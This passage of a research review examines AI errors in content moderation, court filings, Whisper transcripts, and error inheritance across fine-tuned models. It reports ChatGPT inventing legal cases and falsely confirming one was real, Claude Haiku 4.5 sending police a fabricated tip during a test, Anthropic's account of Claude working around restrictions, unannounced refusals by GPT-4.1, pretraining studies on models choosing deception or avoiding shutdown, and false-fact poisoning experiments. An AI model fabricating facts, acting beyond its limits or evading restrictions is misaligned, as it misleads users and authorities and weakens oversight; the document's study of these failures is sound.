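where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of posts on which the system and the annotators agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. If a system and the annotators each call 59% of posts reclaimed, they will agree on about 52% by chance, so a kappa of 0.30 means that they agree on only about 66%. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only when the prompt included detailed definitions.

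Both the results and the annotators' agreement with each other differed by slur. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale on which researchers usually consider 0.8 high.

| Slur | Annotators' agreement on whether the use was reclaimed (alpha) | Systems' agreement with the annotators' majority (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | −0.03 | Below zero for nearly every system, 0.04 at best |
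| f-word | 0.10 | Low, and below zero for some systems |
| b-word | 0.21 | Highest of the three |

Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language that Black communities have reclaimed. This may be true, but the annotators who labeled uses of the n-word agreed with each other slightly less than they would have by labeling at random. A majority vote among six such people may be little better than random, and no system could reliably match it. The researchers also counted every use that was not reclaimed as derogatory. Some posts used the b-word for an actual dog, or the f-slur for cigarettes, as people do in Britain, so neither "reclaimed" nor "derogatory" was correct.

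WildGuard flagged every post with a reclaimed slur as harmful, along with nearly every derogatory post, and classified 37% of the posts correctly. Its developers had designed it to screen requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. LlamaGuard 3's errors are harder to excuse, because its published policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" for characteristics such as race. Reclaimed slurs should not meet that definition, but LlamaGuard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates.

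### Adding definitions and policy text

Chance and Chang tested most of the systems with two prompts. The short one asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. The longer one defined both terms and told the system to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets. They compared the results using the F1 score, which combines the share of reclaimed posts that a system finds with the share of its "reclaimed" labels that are correct. The longer prompt raised the scores of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but lowered those of Llama 3.1 and WildLlama.

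The models' written explanations changed more consistently than their verdicts. When given the longer prompt, the models repeated its vocabulary, including the unusual word "reclamatory", whichever verdict they gave. Chance and Chang infer that definitions affect how models justify a decision more than how they make it. However, the longer prompt also told the models that the author belonged to the group, which the annotators had assumed and the short prompt left out. Some of the improvement may come from this added information.

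The researchers added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest overall gain in the audit, but always answering "reclaimed" would have scored 0.74, because most of the posts were reclaimed. The change mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient. The probability it gave to a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed slurs and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13.

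The models also had to choose among eight categories for how each post used the slur, such as quotation, sarcasm or a discussion of the word itself. Giving the models definitions of the categories raised Gemma 2's accuracy from 25% to 41% and GPT-4o's from 35% to 40%. WildLlama's accuracy fell from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing, because it began to use only three of the categories.

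### Giving a model the rules

ShieldGemma's amended policy is a small example of "policy-as-prompt", in which a platform writes its moderation rules into a model's instructions. This approach is attractive because moderators can change a rule by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that policy-as-prompt cannot replace the way communities govern themselves.

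One technical reason they give is that a developer's instructions take priority over those of the platform using the model, so a platform's moderation rule takes effect only if it is compatible with the developer's instructions. Developers can also change a model's behaviour without notice. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social topics. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more of the text about Israel, although OpenAI had announced no such change. Refusing to write something is different from judging a user's post, but a platform that relied on the same model might find its rules applied differently even though it had not changed them.

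Neumann and colleagues also argue that volunteer moderators learn a community's norms by discussing difficult posts, and revise the rules as the norms change. If a model takes over, the volunteers lose that knowledge and may start to word the rules to suit the model rather than the members. Neumann and colleagues also think that someone must be answerable for a decision and that users must be able to contest it, so they would let models only assist human moderators. Their paper reports no experiment, so it gives reasons to expect these effects but no evidence of how large they are.

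### How much context helps

*Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (Okatsu, Takada and colleagues, 2026) measured how context affects interpretation. The researchers chose 100 messages that looked hard to understand from cybercrime-related channels on Discord, a chat platform. Three graduate students in Japan explained what each message meant, first from the message alone, then with the 20 messages before it and the 20 after it, and finally with access to the channel's whole history, web searches and a language model. Two of OpenAI's open models did the first two tasks. The table shows how many of the 100 explanations matched a reference interpretation.

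| Reader | Message alone | With 40 nearby messages | With full history and outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, on average | 2.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 58 | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33 | 41 | Not tested |

The nearby messages hardly helped the students, who could often tell that a conversation was about crime but did not know the slang. The models knew more slang, and the same messages helped them more, especially the larger model. Context is therefore most useful to a reader who already knows enough to interpret it. One model still misread "How much djs left?" as a question about discounts. In that community, "djs" meant David Jones, an Australian department store.

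These results do not show that models understand such messages better than moderators do, because the students were not moderators and were interpreting English slang in Japanese. Their score of 62.7 is also somewhat inflated, because the same three students later agreed on the reference interpretations, which a security expert reviewed. The students' confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, averaging 78.5 out of 100 for explanations that matched the reference and 75.8 for those that did not.

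### When the deciding facts are missing

Hidden context is information that determines whether an answer is right but is not in the model's input. Kalai and colleagues define error using only the prompt and the response, so their proofs do not apply to cases that depend on hidden context, such as the message to the late friends.

Missing context limits how accurately a system can judge what a post means. Suppose that 70% of the people who post a certain sentence mean it affectionately and 30% mean it as an insult. A system given only the sentence must treat all these posts alike. It makes the fewest errors by allowing every one, and it is then wrong about 30% of them. If the affectionate share is *q*, no system given only the sentence can have an error rate below the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*, whatever its size or amount of training text. The limit disappears if the input also includes who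 is speaking to whom.

In the slur data, one such fact, the author's supposed race, made a large difference. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective API's score for each post containing the n-word with the share of annotators who would report it. On average, the two differed by 42 percentage points when annotators supposed the author was Black, and by 14 points when they supposed the author was not. The API gave each post the same score in both cases, so the annotators' answers must have changed by at least 28 points on average, and no single score could have matched both sets of answers.

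A system that knew more about slang and music could avoid other mistakes about context using only the text. Perspective API gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once because the post used the British slang word for them, even though "smoking" made the meaning clear. It also gave a high score to a paraphrase of a song by the rapper Noname.

### When there is no single right answer

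Telling the annotators which group the author belonged to did not make them agree. On whether to report a post, their alpha was 0.18 when they assumed the author was a member of the group and 0.15 when they assumed otherwise. They may still have imagined different situations. For example, one annotator thought a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, while another considered it nonsense. But interviews with seven annotators suggested that their upbringing and experience of a word also affected their judgments, so two people who knew everything about the late friends might still disagree about whether the message was acceptable.

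*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes ambiguity collapse, which occurs when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model picks one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle or contest its meaning. The paper includes vague terms as well as ambiguous ones. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical or emotional harm, among other things. It is also vague because, even after someone has chosen emotional harm, it may be unclear whether a particular remark is bad enough to count.

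One of their cases comes from an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model about the word's ordinary meaning. Its answer was that the installation could be landscaping, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. The word can mean improving how land looks, maintaining its plants or altering the ground. A judge would normally compare these meanings, choose one and publish reasons that later courts could criticise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object less to the model's unreliability than to the assumption that there was one correct answer.

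A court has to decide who pays, so someone must choose a meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that choosing is often necessary, but they object when the model presents its choice as a fact about the word and nobody notices that there was a choice to make.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues find the same problem when developers use one model to grade another. OpenAI's test for political bias, for instance, uses a grading model to apply phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people with different politics understand differently. In another experiment they describe, several models applied written principles from Anthropic and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. The experiment's researchers proposed making the principles more precise until the disagreement disappeared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this would hide a real difference in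 values, and that models which all gave the same answer might be even more worrying.

Whether they are right depends on the question. If it has one answer that is hard to find, disagreement is error and developers should try to reduce it. But disagreement among several defensible answers is worth reporting to whoever must decide. The disagreement rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. The paper gives examples of ambiguity collapse but does not measure how often it does harm.

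### Whether context can ever be written down

In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) doubts that a system can be given enough information to solve all these problems. He bases his argument on Searle's 1979 claim that no finite set of statements can capture the context of an utterance, because understanding the utterance depends on background assumptions that nobody can fully state.

If a platform allows slurs "between friends", its moderators must decide whether two people who met yesterday are friends and whether a public post can be between friends. They can add a sentence to the policy to answer each question, but someone must interpret those sentences too. Gvoždiak concludes that neither longer inputs nor more training data can supply all the context, and he considers this a more serious objection to language models than the Chinese room argument.

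The argument is convincing about written rules but weaker against models, because a model does not have to receive its background knowledge as a list of statements. It can learn how people treat their friends from millions of examples, much as a child does, without anyone stating the assumptions. People cannot write down the whole context either, and they usually understand one another. The argument also does not show how often the missing assumptions matter. A set of rules might have endless exceptions and still give the right answer in nearly every case that arises.

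Gvoždiak also argues that two people in conversation tend to correct their mismatched assumptions, while a person and a model can never fully do so because the assumptions available to them are too different. He does not show that this difference is permanent. But the point about conversation matters for moderation, because a system usually judges a post without any exchange with its author.

### Errors of a whole system

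In machine learning research, the view that an error can belong to a model and its setting together owes much to *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues. Computer scientists usually define a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore the rest, a habit known as abstraction. Writing about attempts to make algorithms fair, Selbst and colleagues described five "abstraction traps" that result when the ignored part is social. The examples in the table apply these traps to moderation.

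| Trap | The mistake | An example in moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out the people and institutions around the model | Testing a classifier without the reviewers who act on its scores |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a social setting it does not suit | Using WildGuard, a filter for chatbot requests, on social media posts |
| Formalism | Treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept | Counting a post as an attack if its score exceeds 0.7 |
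| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a tool changes the setting it enters | Volunteers losing touch with their community's norms |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best solution must be technological | Automating a decision that a group of friends could make themselves |

An audit of Twitter shows how much the setting can matter. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and found about 0.29% hateful. No automated system could remove most of the hateful tweets without also removing many harmless ones, and GPT-5.1 caught a large share only by flagging far too many tweets.

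The same kind of classifier was useful for choosing which tweets people should review. The 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of the hateful ones. Roughly one tweet in 22 in that group would be hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. In a simulation, the moderators the platform reported employing could prevent only 24.5% of users' engagement with hate. For English, enough moderators to prevent 80% would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. How much hate users see therefore depends on staffing as well as on the classifier. Tonneau and colleagues go further and attribute the persistence of hate speech to how platforms allocate resources rather than to technical limits. That is persuasive for clear cases, but hiring more moderators will not settle what a post means when they disagree about it.

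### How well people do

Human moderators often lack context too. They may not know who wrote a post, and they may come from a different country or generation than its author. A fair test of an AI system compares it with these moderators rather than with a perfect judge. Researchers have measured how much people agree with each other on several related tasks.

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
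|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* | The researchers themselves | Whether posts broke Bluesky's rules | Kappa 0.81 |
| Okatsu and colleagues | Three graduate students | Whether an explanation matched the reference | Alpha 0.54 |
| Chance and colleagues | Members of the groups concerned | Whether a slur was derogatory | Alpha 0.19 to 0.33 |

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports the high figure, which comes from researchers applying the written policy of the social network Bluesky. It suggests that people can agree well when they share a set of rules. But the posts covered many kinds of harm and many were ordinary, so they were probably easier to judge than slurs. Tonneau and colleagues found only moderate agreement about which tweets were hateful, though agreement was higher for extreme tweets. None of the people making these judgments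 were working moderators, who might agree more because of their training or less because they have only seconds to decide.

These figures weaken the claim that people can make social judgments reliably and AI systems cannot. When annotators with personal experience of a slur barely agree with each other, a model's low score against their majority is weak evidence that it understands less than they do. But human disagreement does not justify WildGuard's results, because people who disagree about which reclaimed slurs to allow do not remove all of them.

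### What could reduce the errors

Better models should help with mistakes that come from ignorance, such as those about cigarettes and song lyrics. They might also learn to recognise posts they should not decide alone. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests whether disagreement between AI agents can predict which posts will divide human annotators, so that a platform can send those posts to people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar proposal, in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the policy, who may need to revise it.

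A better model still cannot recover a fact that its input lacks. A platform could often supply missing context, such as earlier messages or whether two people regularly talk to each other. Supplying the author's race or sexuality would be harder to justify, because the platform would have to ask or guess, some users would lie, and people would face different rules for the same words. Extra context also cannot resolve a disagreement between people who already know all the facts.

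In an appeal, the author can explain a joke and so supply facts that the platform did not know to look for. Appeals also suit unwritten assumptions, because people can deal with exceptions as they arise instead of listing them in advance. For contested words, an appeal can produce a reasoned decision from someone accountable for it, though it cannot discover a single right answer. None of these studies measured how often appeals correct mistakes. Appeals by authors also do nothing about insults that the system wrongly allowed, unless the people insulted can complain too. And because appeals come after removal, a reviewer will probably restore a time-sensitive message too late for it to be useful.

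## Case reports of failures in use

An appeal can correct a mistake only if someone notices it. Case reports describe particular errors that reached a court, a transcript or a police force, including who noticed them and how late. A well-documented case proves that a failure occurs in real use and can show how the model's output led to the consequence. It cannot show that the failure is inherent. It also cannot show how often the failure occurs, because nobody writes up the uses in which nothing went wrong.

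### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in Manhattan decided in 2023, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers asked ChatGPT for earlier cases that supported the claim, and it made several up. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered yes. A colleague signed the brief without checking the citations. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and when the court ordered copies, the passenger's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and sanctioned both lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

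The check failed because the lawyer used ChatGPT to verify cases that ChatGPT had supplied. A search of court records would have exposed the fakes in minutes. The system as a whole could therefore have avoided the error, even if the 2023 model could not reliably tell real cases from plausible fakes.

Lawyers can now come across an invented case without opening a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent case. According to the passage quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the reference came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

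Courts have mostly responded by punishing people who do not check AI-generated work. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI. The judge still granted part of his motion, so the damage to a client varies, but the other side and the court lose time in every such case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

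These measures check the model's output without changing the model. They work best on the errors that are easiest to detect. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, but recognizing that a brief misdescribes a real case takes legal knowledge. Hicks warns that AI can also produce arguments that "quietly hurt the client", and a court may never identify those as AI errors.

### Why a count of cases is not a rate

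Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of such decisions. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor. In most of the cases, the people who filed the material were representing themselves.

A case gets onto the list only after several things have happened. Someone used AI to prepare a filing, the AI invented something, the person missed it, and a court noticed and discussed it. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes only documents that address the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and says that the list does not cover all fake citations. The number of recorded cases is therefore roughly

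*N* × *h* × *m* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of filings that people prepared with AI, *h* is the share of drafts with invented material, *m* is the share of those that get past the person filing them, and *d* is the share of the filed ones that a court discovers and writes about.

Nobody knows any of these four numbers. If there were a million filings, 2% of the drafts contained an invented case, people missed a fifth of those, and courts mentioned half of the missed ones in writing, there would be 2,000 recorded cases. Ten million filings with an invention rate of 0.2% would also produce 2,000 if the other two rates stayed the same. A rising count doesn't necessarily mean that models are inventing cases more often, because more people may be using them or judges may have become better at spotting fakes. The large number of people without lawyers may also reflect how many of them use AI,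 how rarely they check its output, or both.

Charlotin's list also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The cause of a false citation can be hard to establish, as in *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026. The court found two fictitious citations in a brief but did not determine where they came from, and the lawyer said that she had not used generative AI to write that section. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) points out that a different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed generative AI as the system responsible. Neither the fake citations nor the lawyer's denial is enough to establish whether AI was used.

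Broader counts mix different kinds of failure. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports a search of published judgments that found at least 25 court cases with AI problems this year. In one, a barrister relied on an invented ruling in a £16 million dispute. In another, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews and asked it for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. The officer was at fault for making that request, and Copilot may have done exactly what the officer wanted.

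Measuring a failure rate requires a fixed set of questions and a record of every answer, including the correct ones. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that look up documents before answering and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. These rates are for answers from the tools of that time and may not match error rates in court filings, because a careful lawyer may catch an error before filing.

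### Invented speech in transcripts

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. Anyone can download it and build it into a product, so people often use it without knowing. It transcribes ordinary speech very well, but it sometimes writes sentences that nobody said.

The best-known evidence is *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues. They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings that includes people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and 38% of these additions were harmful. Some added violence, some made up associations, such as false details about a person, and some implied a false authority. One speaker described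 a boy who was going to take an umbrella, but in Whisper's transcript the boy killed a number of people.

When 1% of clips contain invented text, the share of conversations affected can be much larger. If a medical appointment were cut into 60 clips and each had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, about 45% of appointments would have at least one such clip. The true figure could be lower for patients who speak fluently, because Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in recordings with long pauses.

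By October 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 30,000 clinicians were using a medical transcription tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but it cannot enforce this once someone has downloaded the model. Nabla's tool also deleted the original recordings, which the company said was for data safety, so doctors reviewing the notes could check them only against memory. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) suggests that reviewers can recognise and filter out most invented text in speech transcripts. This is plausible for a sudden mention of a killing, but much less so for an extra symptom or a wrong dose.

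None of this establishes that Whisper harmed a patient. The study measured errors in transcripts of research recordings, and the news report established that clinics relied on a product built from the same model. To connect such errors to harm, someone would have to find an invented sentence in a real patient's notes and show that it changed the treatment, which is very difficult when the audio has been deleted.

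Later researchers have mostly used recordings without speech. The correct transcript is then empty, so any words in the output are invented, and nobody has to judge how serious the errors are. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected the phrases that Whisper produces most often from such recordings, so that software could find and remove them. Many resemble subtitles, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Whisper probably learned them from captioned video, where text nearly always accompanies the sound, much as a language model learns that a date follows "was born on".

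The table brings together results from three tests. The middle column shows the share of recordings without speech for which each model wrote something.

| Model | Wrote text | After a change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, 2025 test | 40% | Not applicable |
| Whisper large-v3, 2026 test | 87% | 27% |
| Whisper small, 2026 test | 73% | 14% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 25% | Not applicable |
| Seed-ASR | 25% | Not applicable |
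| Funasr-ASR | 29% | Not applicable |

The second and third rows come from Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. They found that Whisper's internal activity differs between recordings that lead it to invent text and those that do not. Altering that activity while the model ran reduced the inventions, but accuracy on real speech fell slightly. *Calm-Whisper* reports reducing inventions by more than 80% by changing particular parts of the network, without making speech recognition worse.

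The same version of Whisper scored 40% in one test and 87% in another, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the choice of sounds and settings. Neither number measures how often a clinic's transcripts contain invented text. The last three rows, from *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, show that other models have the problem too. The paper trained a model to register how uncertain a sound is, and that model wrote text for only 4.5% of the noise recordings. A speech model that learns from data therefore need not fill silence with text as often as Whisper does.

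A published remedy helps only the products whose makers install it. Defects may also pass into new models, because developers have trained other models, including Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* concludes that a defect in Whisper "is not contained to Whisper". However, Sanchit Gandhi and colleagues, who built Distil-Whisper, reported in 2023 that it hallucinated less than Whisper on long recordings.

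### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police. In an automated test, Anthropic had told it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described the killing and had a form for tips. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," named the street given on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

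According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Monitoring was the second safeguard, but Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. The police learned of it in October and called the delay "unacceptable". However, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

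The model had information showing that the page was about a killing and that the police ran the form, so it may have misread the situation rather than lacked the facts it needed. It also invented a detail, since the site gave no description of a suspect that anyone could match.

The model may not have known whether anyone would read the form. Developers often test agents on copies of websites, where a made-up tip reaches nobody, and a request for "example tasks" might suggest such a test. Anthropic similarly thinks that Claude was "producing example content" and not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. But if the model was unsure whether the police form was live, it had good reason not to submit it. It could have chosen a harmless task on the page, such as finding the date of the crime.

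The evidence therefore points more to a misjudgment than to a missing fact. The tip would have been harmless as sample text in a mock-up, but it became a false statement to the police when the model sent it. As with the message to the late friends, the meaning of the act depends on more than the words, but here most of the relevant context was on the page.

One run cannot settle the question, but researchers could do so by putting the same page on a private server and repeating the test many times. In half the runs, they would add a sentence saying that the site is live and that detectives read every tip. If the model stopped sending tips only when told this, it had either lacked the fact or failed to consider it. If it still sent them, the problem would lie in how it weighs such facts. The runs would also show how often the model sends tips.

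Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classifies the tip as a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted. The company attributes most of the other actions it disclosed to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. Persistence does not explain the tip well, because nothing was blocking Claude.

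Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models, and has built software that blocked all the disclosed cases when tested on them. This is a useful minimum, but the designers already knew those cases, so the result is weaker evidence that the software would stop a new kind of mistake. The disclosure covers only cases that Anthropic has identified so far. Unlike a court, the company knows how many tests it ran, and could in principle search them all and publish a rate.

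## Measurements of how errors spread when many applications share a model

One model's failure rate does not show whether other systems fail on the same cases. Errors can spread between applications in three ways. An application can inherit a defect from the model it is built on, as products built on Whisper can inherit its invented sentences. Several applications can fail the same people because their developers used the same data or the same model. Models that different companies built separately can also make the same mistakes. Switching to another company's model therefore avoids an error only if the new model does not share it.

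### Whether further training removes a flaw

Developers often adapt a foundation model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "catastrophic inheritance" for the harm that flaws in pretraining data cause after fine-tuning. These flaws include corrupted text, topics with too few examples, and toxic material. The paper cites a 2022 finding by Zhang and colleagues that fine-tuned models inherited hidden security weaknesses about half the time.

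Some of their examples don't show inherited faults, though. In one, fine-tuning on only ten training examples weakened the effect of a model's safety training, so the fault came from the fine-tuning. To separate the causes, researchers have to vary the pretrained model and the later training independently.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three times on each of two datasets. They then tested the resulting models for 32 biases known from human psychology. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model chooses how much to allocate to some purpose. In a second version, it is first asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. If it then chooses a higher figure than in the first version, the irrelevant number has influenced it.

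Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, but neither way of grouping the models separated them well. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation), grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the experiment cannot show that the pretraining data was responsible. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

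Tests of a base model may reveal little about the biases its fine-tuned versions will inherit. On one test of whether prior beliefs distort judgments about logic, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero before fine-tuning. Afterwards, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most versions of OLMo still scored below zero and most versions of T5 still scored above it.

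In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied stereotypes about occupations in four models. Each sentence in their test mentions two occupations and contains "he" or "she", and the model has to decide which person the pronoun refers to. Its bias for an occupation is the difference between how often it picks that occupation with "he" and with "she". In all four models, the model's biases when it continued a text correlated at 0.94 or more with its biases when it answered a prompted question.

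A correlation that high means the same occupations stayed biased in the same direction, but the biases may still have shrunk. Llama 3 70B's average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers prompted it with a question.

Earlier studies, mostly of fine-tuned models similar to BERT, had generally found little relation between bias before and after adaptation. *From Global to Local* (2025) reached a similar result for CLIP, a model that links images with text. It examined 28 combinations of bias measures and personal attributes, and none of the measures gave consistently strong correlations. The choice of measures may explain part of the disagreement, since Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure before and after adaptation, while many earlier researchers used two different ones.

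Worse pretraining data does not always produce a worse final model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, varying only the training text about AI systems. They then asked each version what an AI assistant would do in situations where it could, for instance, deceive people or avoid being shut down. The version trained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 45% of the time. The rate was 51% for a version trained on extra accounts of AI behaving badly and 9% for one trained on extra accounts of AI behaving well.

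All the versions then had the same post-training. When prompted to behave well, the ordinary version still chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the version with good examples 9%, so the influence of pretraining persisted. But the version with extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found something similar with toxic language. Training small models on more toxic text made them more toxic at first but made the toxicity easier to remove, apparently because the models had formed a clearer internal representation of it.

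Other effects of pretraining are more durable. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured the statistical traces that particular documents leave in the model OLMo 2 and found that about 90% of the raw effect survived full post-training, though these traces are not themselves errors. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two research groups that found behaviour learned in pretraining harder to remove than behaviour learned later.

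### From a false fact to a wrong decision

An application may behave correctly despite inheriting a false belief from its model, and fact checks may miss a false belief it has inherited. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued the training of eight models with 1,000 false statements about each chosen country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained otherwise identical models on true statements instead. A simple program then picked a country's capital from eight cities, using the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities.

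The table shows results for four of the models. The arrows run from training on true statements to training on false ones.

| Model | Preferred the false capital when tested directly | Program picked the false capital | Program picked the right capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 7% → 21% | 57% → 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 3% → 13% | 88% → 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 1% → 3% | 96% → 88% |
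| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 0.3% → 3% | 99% → 96% |

The models almost always preferred the false capital when tested directly, but the program rarely chose it, partly because its rule can correct one wrong answer in seven. The gap also appeared in single answers. When a question separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side only 42% of the time, compared with 27–29% after training on true statements.

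The false fact also caused other errors. With Gemma, the program picked the false capital 10 points more often and the right one 26 points less often, so most of the new errors were other cities. Someone investigating those errors would have no obvious reason to suspect a false statement about Berlin.

Direct questions also did not always reveal the problem. In tests of the smallest model with half as many false statements, 63 decisions switched from the right capital to the false one. In 26 of these, the model still ranked the right capital above the false one when tested directly. Further training on true statements restored the direct answers but did not fully repair the decisions. A developer who checked only the direct answers might therefore conclude too early that the correction had worked.

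Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires they suspected were lit deliberately. Models trained on the posts generated claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. The models often repeated the story without the number, so a filter that searched for "183" would have missed those accounts.

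### Applications that share data or a model

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Rishi Bommasani and four colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis. It predicts that systems built from the same components will more often all fail the same people. To test this, they needed a measure that would not rise simply because the systems were inaccurate. They used

*H* = share of people whom every system fails / (*f*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub> × … × *f*<sub>*k*</sub>),

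where *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>*k*</sub> are the failure rates of the *k* systems. The denominator is the share of people whom every system would fail if the failures were independent.

Suppose three firms each wrongly reject two of ten good candidates. If they decided independently, all three would be expected to reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the candidates. If all three reject the same two people, that share is 20% and *H* is 20 / 0.8 = 25. If each rejects different people, *H* is zero. *H* can be large even when few people are rejected. If each firm rejected only 1% of good candidates, and always the same ones, *H* would be 10,000.

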